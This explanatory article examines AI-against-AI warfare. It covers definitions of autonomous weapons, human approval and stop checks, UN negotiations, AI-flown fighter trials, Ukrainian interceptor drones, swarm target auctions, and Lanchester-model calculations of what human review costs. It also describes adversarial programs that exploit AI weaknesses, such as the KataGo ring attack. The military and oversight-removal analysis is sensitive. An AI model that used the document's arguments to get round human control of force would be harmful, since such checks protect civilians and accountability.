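# AI against AI in war, and whether human safeguards survive the pressure

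## What it means for AI to direct force on both sides

AI-against-AI warfare is armed conflict in which automated systems on both sides find targets, direct forces or fire weapons, and react to each other. Parts of it are decades old. Warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor's order, and those missiles steer themselves. Newer software covers much more of a battle. Computer vision lets a small drone recognise a vehicle, and planning programs propose which targets to strike and in what order. No war has yet used AI at every level on both sides, so knowledge of such a war is piecemeal, drawn from combat, experiments, wargames, analogies and models.

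Much of the argument over these systems concerns human checks, the points at which a person must approve, or can stop, a use of force. A check takes time and usually needs a working radio link. A commander fighting machines that react in seconds may have neither, and may suspect that the enemy has already dropped its own checks. How much the commander loses by dropping a check depends on where in the process that check occurs.

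### Weapons that select and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This is close to the wording in the U.S. Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) uses a similar test, which is whether the weapon picks its target from sensor data with no human input when it does so.

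Neither test depends on the weapon's appearance or sophistication. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone may make every decision about force, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls it arguably autonomous under the American definition. Whoever launches such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

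A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to approve. The Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it would field a network of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer promised that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Directive 3000.09 does not cover systems that are not themselves weapons, and Just Security finds it unclear where AI that plans and carries out operations would fall.

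That gap matters because both kinds of system can take the decision away from people. An autonomous weapon does so openly, at the moment of attack. With decision support, a person still approves the attack, but chooses from the software's suggestions and usually knows the target only through the software's description of it. If recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them, people end up approving them without a proper check. The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is usually called automation bias. If an officer approves a target from such a list and sends a drone that can attack only approved targets, the attack formally involves no autonomous weapon, even though software did nearly all the work.

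### One drone strike, step by step

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. The engagement cycle includes those steps and adds judging the result. In an invented example, a crew launches a drone with an explosive charge to hunt tanks behind the enemy's front line. Most of the steps correspond to functions that the Department of Defense names in its directive.

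1. Search: the drone flies over an area and its camera picks up objects.
2. Identification: software matches one of the shapes to a stored description and labels it a tank.
3. Tracking: the software keeps hold of the tank as it moves or passes behind trees.
4. Ranking: if there are several tanks, the software puts them in order of importance.
5. Selection: a person, or the software, settles on one tank as the target.
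6. Release: a person, or the software, starts the attack and fixes its timing.
7. Terminal guidance: onboard software steers the drone through the last part of its dive without a radio link.
8. Assessment: the crew, or a second drone, looks at the wreck and judges whether to strike again.

American policy classifies a weapon as "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator selected the individual target or specific group of targets. Software may still search for, identify, track and rank targets, time the attack and steer the dive.

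With a human in the loop, a drone that finds a tank attacks only after an operator has looked at the picture and approved. With a human on the loop, the drone selects and attacks the target by itself while the operator watches, perhaps with a few seconds to abort. With a human out of the loop, the crew set a search area and a target description before launch, and after that nobody approves the attack or can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these three positions to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

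The degree of human control can change during an attack. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, had a human pilot for most of the flight, but terminal guidance could pursue the selected target even after the data link failed. The operator of such a weapon has approved the attack but may be unable to call it off, so approving and stopping are separate checks. Similarly, if a drone with a human on the loop loses its link and doesn't break off the attack by itself, the human is out of the loop.

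The same hardware can also operate under different degrees of human control. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which Just Security reads as a human in the loop. On that reading, the Altius remains semi-autonomous partly because of standard operating procedure, which an armed force can change much faster than it can build a new weapon.

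### Three levels at which opposing systems can meet

At the lowest level, one automated weapon fights another. The simplest case is an automatic gun firing at a self-steering missile, an exchange that lasts seconds or minutes. This already happens in combat, though mostly in narrow forms like that one. More flexible weapons have begun to appear. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets with no operator. Dogfights between AI-flown fighter aircraft are still confined to simulation and flight tests.

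Outsiders often cannot tell how autonomous a strike was, because a drone's wreckage does not show whether a person triggered the strike. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this and says a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions.

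One level up, both sides may use battle-management software, which combines sensor reports, assigns weapons to targets and proposes where units should go. One side's software then responds to movements that the other side's may have suggested. In combat, this software is used as decision support. Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires. The Pentagon's position in June was that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But in its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, the department foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, and accepts that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. There is no public record of a battle in which such software commanded both sides without people approving its plans, so the evidence for that comes from exercises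 and simulations.

At the highest level, each side's national leaders take advice from an AI system on whether to threaten, strike or negotiate. These systems don't fire weapons, but they could escalate a crisis if each responds to the other side's moves, which the other system helped shape, by recommending something stronger. Officials can already consult chatbots, but there is no public evidence that two governments have managed a military crisis this way. Researchers know about it only from simulated crises in which language models play the leaders or their staff.

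People have much more time to decide at some levels than at others. A crew facing a missile may have less than a minute, a headquarters may have hours, and a cabinet often has days. A human check that is too slow for the crew can therefore be practical for the cabinet, and anyone who claims that war has become too fast for people needs to specify which level they mean.

### The safeguards that a commander or government could remove

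Approval of each attack gets most of the attention, but there are other safeguards. The list below draws on Directive 3000.09 and the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS). The group changed the draft before adopting a final report in September 2026.

- Approval of each attack. On a drone that can already do the rest by itself, removing this may take little more than a new order or a software setting.
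- The power to stop an attack. The UN draft asks for weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that destroy or disable themselves. A stop button is worth little if the link is down or the attack is over before the operator understands it.
- Limits on area, time and target type. The UN draft adds a limit on the number of attacks, and would keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants more: the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule confining the rest to objects that are military by nature.
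- The default when the link is lost. A drone can return, circle, destroy itself or carry on. Under the American directive a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits must break off or ask an operator. Jamming rules out asking, so such a weapon has to break off, but one that is still within its limits may continue.
- Testing before fielding. The Pentagon's standard is realistic trials against opponents who adapt, with new tests after changes to the system. In wartime that is a heavy demand, because each enemy countermeasure calls for another software update.
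- Political authorisation. Many American autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need.

Limits on area, time and target type have an advantage over approval and stopping because people set them before launch, so they can keep working through jamming if the weapon's navigation and sensors still function. But they are easy to loosen. People can widen a search box from two kilometres to twenty, or change the target from "this column of tanks" to "any armoured vehicle", without changing the weapon or its official category.

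Governments already disagree about what a weapon should do by default when it loses its link to its operators and they can no longer stop it. On 31 August 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Turkey objected to a change in the draft. Its delegate argued that some systems must keep limited autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when communications fail or the enemy jams them.

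### Why states disagree on what counts as autonomous

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The American Phalanx, an automatic warship gun that entered service around 1980, helps illustrate the dispute over how to define them. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer classifies it as a threat, and in automatic mode the gun fires while the crew watches.

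Under Directive 3000.09 such a gun is autonomous because it can select and attack targets without further input from its crew. The crew can override it, but the Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. People who use "autonomous" to mean that the human is out of the loop would not call it autonomous. The Pentagon exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks by firing at equipment and not at people. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. So a good deal of machine-against-machine fighting can go ahead under American policy without the three officials' approval.

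The answer also depends on whether the definition of an autonomous weapon includes the word "lethal". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025), written for the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, records that China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States all wanted to keep it. Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and many others replied that the laws of war do not classify weapons by lethality, and that an autonomous weapon can wound people or wreck buildings without killing anyone. In August 2026 Russia proposed limiting the definition to attacks "causing death to a person". That would probably exclude a gun that shoots only at missiles, and might exclude a drone that attacks only empty vehicles.

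The word "identify" caused similar trouble. Several delegations wanted the definition to mention only selecting and attacking, while a few insisted on adding "identify". Some of those few meant recognising an object that fits a description, but others seemed to mean writing the description. The ICRC warned that the second meaning would exclude many autonomous weapons. It would exclude the ship's gun, because engineers wrote the description of a threat that the gun uses.

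The expert group settled part of this in September 2026. Just before it adopted its report, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record that the working description depends on what a system can do. The group had considered tests based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them, according to a United Nations transcript. He did not mention missile defences, but it seems clear that a purely defensive gun still fits the description if it can identify, select and attack by itself. A later agreement could still exempt such a gun, and Italy had asked to leave such exclusions for later negotiations.

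The chair also addressed groups of targets. The ICRC had warned that if a commander could select tanks in general as a group, a weapon that then chose which tanks to attack would fall outside the description. Pakistan made the same point about weapons sent against a category of objects over a wide area. The chair answered that the people planning the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example a particular formation, and that a class of targets does not qualify. Directive 3000.09 makes the same distinction, but it is harder to apply in the field. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm, many drones that coordinate with one another, sent against a tank formation that scatters in the twenty minutes before they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then attack the tanks one by one under the original approval.

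The dispute over wording reflects a worry about later restrictions. France and Pakistan argued for a broad description on the ground that a description prohibits nothing by itself. But any later ban would start from that description, so a government that already fields such weapons, or plans to, has reason to be more cautious. Varella suspects that some of the states insisting on the word "lethal" want delay, or a treaty that covers very little. She writes as a campaigner, and the militaries concerned do have a real interest in keeping their missile defences. In November 2026 governments gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that they left open whether it will be binding.

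## How machines fight machines: dogfights, interceptor drones and swarms

The best public evidence on machines fighting machines comes from the air. Air forces have tested software pilots in simulators and over test ranges since 2020, and in Ukraine cheap drones hunt other drones every day. The software pilots are sophisticated but have so far flown only in trials, while most of the interceptor drones used in combat still need a human pilot for the last few hundred metres.

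### Fighter aircraft flown by software

In August 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams each wrote a program to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight in which the pilots can see each other. The programs first fought one another, and the winner, from the small Maryland company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their fights, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

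The runner-up used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts itself towards whatever scores well. It had learned several specialised ways of flying and switched between them during a fight. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that it also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0, so Heron's result did not depend on one particular design. But Aviation Today (2020) pointed out that Heron's program always had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in a real fight.

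DARPA and the US Air Force held the first such dogfights with real aircraft in 2023. AI software flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, against crewed F-16s over California, and the jets came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), writing for the Air Force's own test wing in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the software off during the dogfights, but gives no score. The flights are good evidence that software can fly a fighter safely near another aircraft, but weak evidence about who would win a dogfight.

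Later trials moved to longer ranges, where pilots fight with radar and missiles and may never see each other. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. On the third flight, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs cut off outside command-and-control data to see whether Centaur could manage without it. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Centaur flew the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles, but again gives no score. A Saab executive said afterwards that a human pilot could no longer count on beating an AI-supported fighter. Saab has an interest in the software as well as the aircraft because it owns 5% of Helsing, according to Breaking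 Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*.

In the earlier X-62A dogfights, people locked onto the target while the software flew. In tests that ended in April 2026, the software did both, using live data from an infrared sensor to lock onto a crewed T-38 trainer and steering the X-62A to intercept it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 such intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed, which supplied the AI agent and the sensor pod, doesn't mention in its press release how many attempts failed. In February, the same aircraft had practised evading missiles under AI control, with a pilot able to override the AI, according to Stickney's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* (2026).

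The software can now fly aircraft other than the one-of-a-kind X-62A. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, which lets the pilot hand over or take back control with a switch. The programme's manager said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of a real war.

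The US Air Force also plans to have 500 uncrewed wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, ready for combat by 2032. They take orders from people in crewed fighters or on the ground. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* reports that in February 2026 a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours on mission-level commands from an operator. By September the YFQ-42A was flying alongside crewed fighters, but teaming trials were still to come, according to Trevithick's *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (2026). A month later an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions in flight and left its software to work out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in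 Airborne Control Test*.

The YFQ-44A has fired an inert missile at a digital target, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The YFQ-42A has also fired a missile at a digital target, Stassis reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026).

The U.S. Air Force promises in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. In the same statement, a general says the tests validate that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits the pilot sets. Both can be true if the pilot gives permission and the software does the rest, but then human approval is mostly a rule about how crews use the aircraft, much as it is with the Altius drone.

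In these flights, AI-flown jets faced crewed aircraft or digital targets, never each other. Of these trials, the 2020 tournament came closest to AI-against-AI air combat, and it took place entirely in a simulator.

### Interceptor drones over Ukraine

Russia sends Shahed-type drones, which can carry a large explosive charge up to 2,000 kilometres, against Ukrainian cities. Nearer the front it uses smaller Lancet and Molniya drones. Ukraine responds partly with interceptor drones, which ram the attacker or explode next to it. This combat between machines is one-sided, because most Shaheds fly to coordinates that their crews set before launch and do not react to the interceptor.

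Only some steps of an interception run without a person. A ground radar finds the attacker and can guide the interceptor to within a few hundred metres. The interceptor must then be steered to within about a metre of the target, usually using one cheap camera. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) reports that pilots mostly still do this last part by hand, because the classical guidance formulas need a constant view of the target and work poorly when it manoeuvres.

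The Bagnet, one of the newer interceptor drones, carries software from the French start-up Alta Ares that picks out the Russian drone and steers towards it at the end of the flight, according to UNIAN's *Модернизация перехватчиков происходит крайне быстро*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. The Octopus interceptor is designed to go further, detecting and destroying drones without a person approving each interception, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. That would leave a human on the loop at most. The article gives no combat results for the Octopus and says most systems in Ukraine still have an operator in or on the loop. Near Kyiv, more than a dozen robotic gun turrets also use AI and computer vision against jet-powered drones, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026).

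Much of the demand for automation comes from a shortage of pilots. UNIAN reports that Ukraine makes more interceptors than it has people to fly them. One answer is remote control, which pilots in Kyiv basements already use to shoot down Shaheds hundreds of kilometres away. This keeps a person in the loop as long as the internet connection holds. If software could fly the final approach reliably, one pilot could look after several interceptors.

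Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation, in stages of increasing difficulty, to fly a small winged interceptor using one camera. The network operated the throttle and control surfaces directly, without a conventional autopilot. In simulation it beat two classical guidance methods under most conditions, and in real flights it intercepted manoeuvring winged drones. However, the aircraft's top speed was about 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour), too slow to chase down a Shahed, which according to the paper flies at more than 250 kilometres per hour.

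Speed has become the main problem in combat too. Russia now sends many jet-powered Shaheds, and the fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reach only 300 to 400 kilometres per hour, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026). Manufacturers were training AI to help guide the chase, and said that building enough of the new prototypes and training pilots could take up to six months. Eight Ukrainian companies had said the previous winter that their interceptors were ready for the jets, but they proved unready in combat, according to Mukhina's *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* (2026).

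Even so, Ukraine's defences as a whole stop most attack drones. The figures below come from the Ukrainian General Staff, as reported in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Slower drones stopped | Reported by |
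|---|---|---|---|
| October | 66% | 89% | UA.News |
| 1–10 November | 83% (1,406 of 1,695) | 91% (1,662 of 1,824) | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 22–28 November | 77% (871 of 1,126) | 91% | UNN |

These are one side's wartime figures. In an interview covered by UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026), President Zelenskyy gave a rate of about 70% for jet-powered drones, lower than either November figure. The figures also combine the results of fighter aircraft, missiles, guns, electronic warfare and interceptor drones, so they don't show how well the interceptor drones did by themselves. The November figures for slower drones include decoys, and the table counts shooting down a decoy as a success, although that may be what the Russians wanted.

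Ukraine reported stopping 7,225 of 7,947 Lancets and Molniyas near the front in the week to 4 November, again about 91%. About 100 a day still got through. A basic Molniya cost about $1,500 in May 2026 and a Lancet may cost up to $68,000, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). Press reports in 2025 put the Sting, a widely used Ukrainian interceptor, at roughly $2,500. A Sting may therefore cost far less than a Lancet, but it costs more than a basic Molniya, even before counting misses. Shooting down a Molniya may still be worth the expense, since the drone could have hit a vehicle or killed the crew.

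### How a swarm divides its targets

Several hundred Shaheds that arrive on the same night are a swarm only if they coordinate. Coordination matters because drones that all choose the nearest target waste most of their attacks. A central computer could assign the targets, but the whole group would then depend on that computer and its radio links. The drones can instead assign targets among themselves by holding an auction.

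Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published a well-known method of this kind in 2009, the consensus-based auction algorithm. In its simplest form each drone takes one target:

1. Each drone gives every target a score for how well placed it is to attack, based for example on distance and remaining battery.
2. Each drone without a target looks for those where its score beats the highest bid it knows of, and bids on the best of them.
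3. Each drone sends its neighbours a list of the highest bids it knows of, with the bidders' identities.
4. Each drone updates its own list, keeping the higher bid for every target. A drone that has been outbid gives up its target.
5. The drones repeat steps 2 to 4 until the lists stop changing.

Suppose three drones face three targets with the scores below. Drone B can exchange messages with both of the others, but A and C are out of each other's range.

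| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Drone B | 80 | 75 | 30 |
| Drone C | 60 | 50 | 40 |

All three first bid on target 1. B receives A's bid of 90 and drops out, and C receives B's bid of 80 and drops out. In the second round, B bids 75 on target 2 and C bids 50 on it. C then receives B's higher bid and takes target 3 in the third round. The total score of 205 is the best possible here. C never had a link to A, but B passed on A's bid.

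The method does not always find the best division. Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the scores, the total score is at least half of the best possible, and that the drones reach agreement as long as messages can pass between all of them. If jamming splits the swarm, each part can finish its own auction, so two drones may attack the same tank. If the enemy shoots down a drone, the others can cancel its bids and auction its target again.

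The auction doesn't check whether a target is really a tank or whether attacking it is lawful. A person can check both beforehand by approving the list of targets, and the drones can then settle which drone attacks which target without further approval. So a swarm with no central controller can still be under human control. The problem arises when the drones are allowed to add targets that no person has approved.

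Drones have coordinated in larger numbers in tests than in combat. In October 2016 the Pentagon released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones from three fighter jets over California, and the drones made collective decisions and flew in formation. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 combat operations, usually with three drones at a time. Large armed swarms that coordinate across land, sea and air are still mostly a forecast. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's ambassador in London and former top commander, predicts them for the near future, according to The Cipher Brief.

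### Lanchester's square law and the price of human review

Commanders want swarms partly because numbers matter more than one might expect. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out why during the First World War, using a model that takes only a few lines to derive.

Let A and B be the numbers of drones on the two sides. Each drone on side A destroys *a* enemy drones per minute, and each drone on side B destroys *b*. Each side then loses drones at a rate that depends on how many enemies are firing at it:

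dA/dt = −*b*B

dB/dt = −*a*A

Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of time and leaves *a*A dA = *b*B dB. Integrating both sides gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

*a*A² − *b*B² = constant

Under this square law, a swarm's strength grows in proportion to its drones' firing rate and to the square of their number, because extra drones both add fire and spread the enemy's fire over more targets.

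If 100 drones fight 80 of equal quality, with *a* and *b* both 1, the constant is 100² − 80² = 3,600. When the smaller side has none left, the larger side has √3,600 = 60 drones, having lost 40 and destroyed 80.

Now suppose the larger side has a person review each attack, which halves its firing rate. Its strength is 0.5 × 100² = 5,000, against 80² = 6,400 for the smaller side. The larger side loses all its drones, and the smaller side keeps √1,400, or about 37.

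The larger side could add some human review and still win. It breaks even when its firing rate is 64% of the enemy's, because 0.64 × 100² = 6,400 = 80². If a drone needs ten seconds for each attack, review can add about five and a half seconds before the advantage is gone. The commander could also make up for slower firing with more drones. At half the enemy's firing rate, 114 drones would narrowly beat 80. Under this model, a force can therefore keep its human checks, but may need more drones to do so, in this case 14 more.

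Real combat violates most of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that every drone can reach every enemy, moves on to a new target at once, and never fires at one that is already destroyed, and that the fight continues until one side has nothing left. It leaves out reinforcements, terrain and luck. In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted Lanchester's equations to daily records from the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and found that no version with constant rates matched the records very well.

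Interceptor drones break another assumption, because each one can attack only once. If every interceptor destroys itself together with one enemy drone, 100 against 80 leaves 20, not 60. Attack drones on their way to a city also don't shoot back at the interceptors, so a slow review does the defender no harm until an attacker gets past, and then the defender may lose a power station.

Human review doesn't have to slow every drone by the same proportion, either. People can approve targets before the fight starts, or work in parallel. But the number of reviewers can limit the number of attacks. If ten people can each approve six attacks per minute, the force can make at most 60 attacks per minute, whether it has 100 drones or 1,000. At that limit, adding drones no longer brings the advantage the square law predicts. Ukraine already has a similar problem, with more interceptors than pilots to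 fly them.

### Decoys, spoofing and learned attacks

Lanchester's equations also assume that the drones shoot at the right targets. An attacker can cheaply prevent this by adding decoys, as Russia does with the Gerbera and Parodiya in its raids. Suppose that 50 armed drones arrive with 50 decoys, and the defender has 60 interceptors that never miss but cannot tell the two apart. On average, 30 interceptors would hit decoys and 20 armed drones would get through, whereas none would get through without the decoys.

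Spoofing instead misleads a drone's navigation. A transmitter imitates satellite signals to give the drone a false position, so it flies off course with no apparent fault. ABC News reports that Ukraine uses electronic warfare and AI to steer incoming drones into narrow corridors where interceptors have a better chance of stopping them. It doesn't name the technique, but spoofing can do this.

Learned attacks are more subtle. An attacker trains one program against another until it finds behaviour that makes the other fail. In the best-known case, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. Its main trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones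 and then to surround the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the trick: a KataGo trained on hand-made examples of it, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the attacks already known, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

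The analogy between Go and war is limited because the researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked. An army would need a working copy of the enemy's software or a good imitation of it. Captured drones might provide one, but frequent software updates would make it outdated. Exploitable weaknesses do exist, though. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained their interceptor mainly on chases from behind. In simulation it caught 83% of targets that way, but only 47% when the approach began at 45 degrees. An enemy who found that out could program its drones to turn as soon as an interceptor appeared, without understanding the neural network.

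Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, expects opponents to attack military AI with poisoned training data, misleading inputs and electronic warfare. It also warns that, even without an attack, a targeting model can be wrong with high confidence in a place unlike the one it was trained for. *BVR Sim* (Sun, 2026) reports a small test of how well combat skills transfer between aircraft. A simulated pilot trained only on the F-16 won an average of 45.5% of its fights in four other aircraft, after adjustments to each aircraft's controls. Some skill carried over, but an air force would want to know that win rate before going into battle.

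### Why shared software makes losses sudden

A flaw in drone software is present in every copy, whereas a human pilot's bad habit is usually limited to that pilot. The shared flaw can therefore cause many losses at once, even if the average number of losses stays the same.

Suppose a commander sends out 100 drones, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, for example because of a bad battery. The average loss is 5 drones. The chance of losing fewer than ten is about 97%, and the chance of losing all 100 is effectively zero. Now suppose the batteries are sound but the drones all run the same program, and there is a 5% chance that the enemy has found a flaw that defeats it. The average loss is still 5, but the commander now has a 5% chance of losing all 100 drones and otherwise loses none.

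Against the 80 enemy drones of the earlier example, independent failures make little difference: the larger side starts with 95 working drones and still wins with about 51 left. With the common flaw, it usually finishes with 60, but one time in 20 none of its drones work. Spare drones can make up for bad batteries but not for the flaw, because they run the same program. A long series of successes also gives little reassurance, since a fleet with an undiscovered flaw has the same record as a fleet without one.

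Running different software in different drones reduces this risk, but two programs are not enough here. If 50 drones run each program, and each program has its own 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of losing all 100 drones falls to 0.25%. However, the chance of losing exactly half rises to 9.5%, and the remaining 50 would lose to the enemy's 80. With ten independent programs, the chance of being left with fewer drones than the enemy is only about 1%. But an armed force would have to write, test and update all ten, and it is difficult to make them independent if they use the same type of camera, training data or satellite link.

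Ukraine briefly experienced a shared failure on 24 July 2025, when a fault in Starlink's internal software interrupted its satellite internet service around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that Starlink was down along the entire front. Many drones did not depend on it, but the units that did lost their connection at the same moment.

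People can limit such losses if the failures don't all happen at once. A commander who sends 20 drones first and sees all of them turn away from the target can hold back the other 80. The commander can't do this if all 100 attack together, as the square law implies they should.

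## Why the human check comes under pressure: seconds, jamming and fear of the rival

Human checks come under pressure from speed, jamming and the suspicion that the enemy has already dropped its own checks. For example, a commander who sends 20 drones ahead and holds back the other 80 needs time to see how the first ones fare, and the enemy can take that time away. The effects of speed can mostly be calculated, and those of jamming are visible in combat in Ukraine. The argument that rivalry weakens human checks rests mainly on game theory and on what officials fear.

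### How many targets people can review in time

Suppose that k operators each need r seconds to review one target, and that they have a window of W seconds before it is too late to attack. Each operator can review W/r targets, so together they can review

kW/r targets.

In a hypothetical raid, a radar detects 60 drones 10 kilometres away. Four operators each take ten seconds to look at a target and approve an attack on it.

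| Speed of the drones | Window | Targets the operators can review | Drones nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s (180 km/h) | 200 seconds | 80 | 0 |
| 150 m/s (540 km/h) | 67 seconds | about 26 | about 34 |

The operators finish reviewing the slower raid with 50 seconds to spare. In the faster raid, more than half of the drones arrive before anyone has looked at them. The formula slightly overestimates the number of reviews in this case, because each operator finishes six and runs out of time during the seventh, for a total of 24 completed reviews.

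Real windows are shorter because an interceptor also needs time to reach its target. If the operators must approve interceptions at least 30 seconds before the drones arrive, they can still review the whole slow raid but only 12 of the fast drones. The attacker can also add decoys, and 30 of them would make even the slow raid too large for four operators to review.

Leaving aside the interceptors' flight time, the defender could review all 60 fast drones by using ten operators instead of four, installing a radar that detects the drones at 22.5 kilometres, or cutting each review to little more than four seconds. Extra operators and better radars cost money, while shorter reviews have no noticeable drawback until the first mistake. The operators could also approve whole groups at once. If the drones fly in six tight formations, four operators can review them in 20 seconds, provided that no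 friendly aircraft is flying among them.

The argument for dropping individual approval is most convincing in air defence. According to the opinion article in The Cipher Brief, requiring a person to approve every interception in a saturation attack can lead to more casualties than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second under rules people set in advance. The target is usually a machine sent to kill someone, so a wrong decision to fire often wastes only an interceptor.

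The harm can be much greater, though. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that countries have not used the automatic modes of their air defences widely in combat. Even so, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

Many other decisions are much less urgent. Avengers, a Ukrainian decision-support system, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and other cameras, according to The Cipher Brief. Checking each for one minute would take 200 hours a week, or five full-time analysts. Ten minutes each would take 50 analysts, a large but feasible number for a country at war. Some targets will have moved by the time a person looks at them, but unlike a shortage of seconds, a shortage of staff is a problem a government can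 fix.

Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russian oil refineries give people even more time, because a refinery doesn't move and they can choose it days in advance. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that flies these missions, receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the target and sets out the flight minute by minute, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

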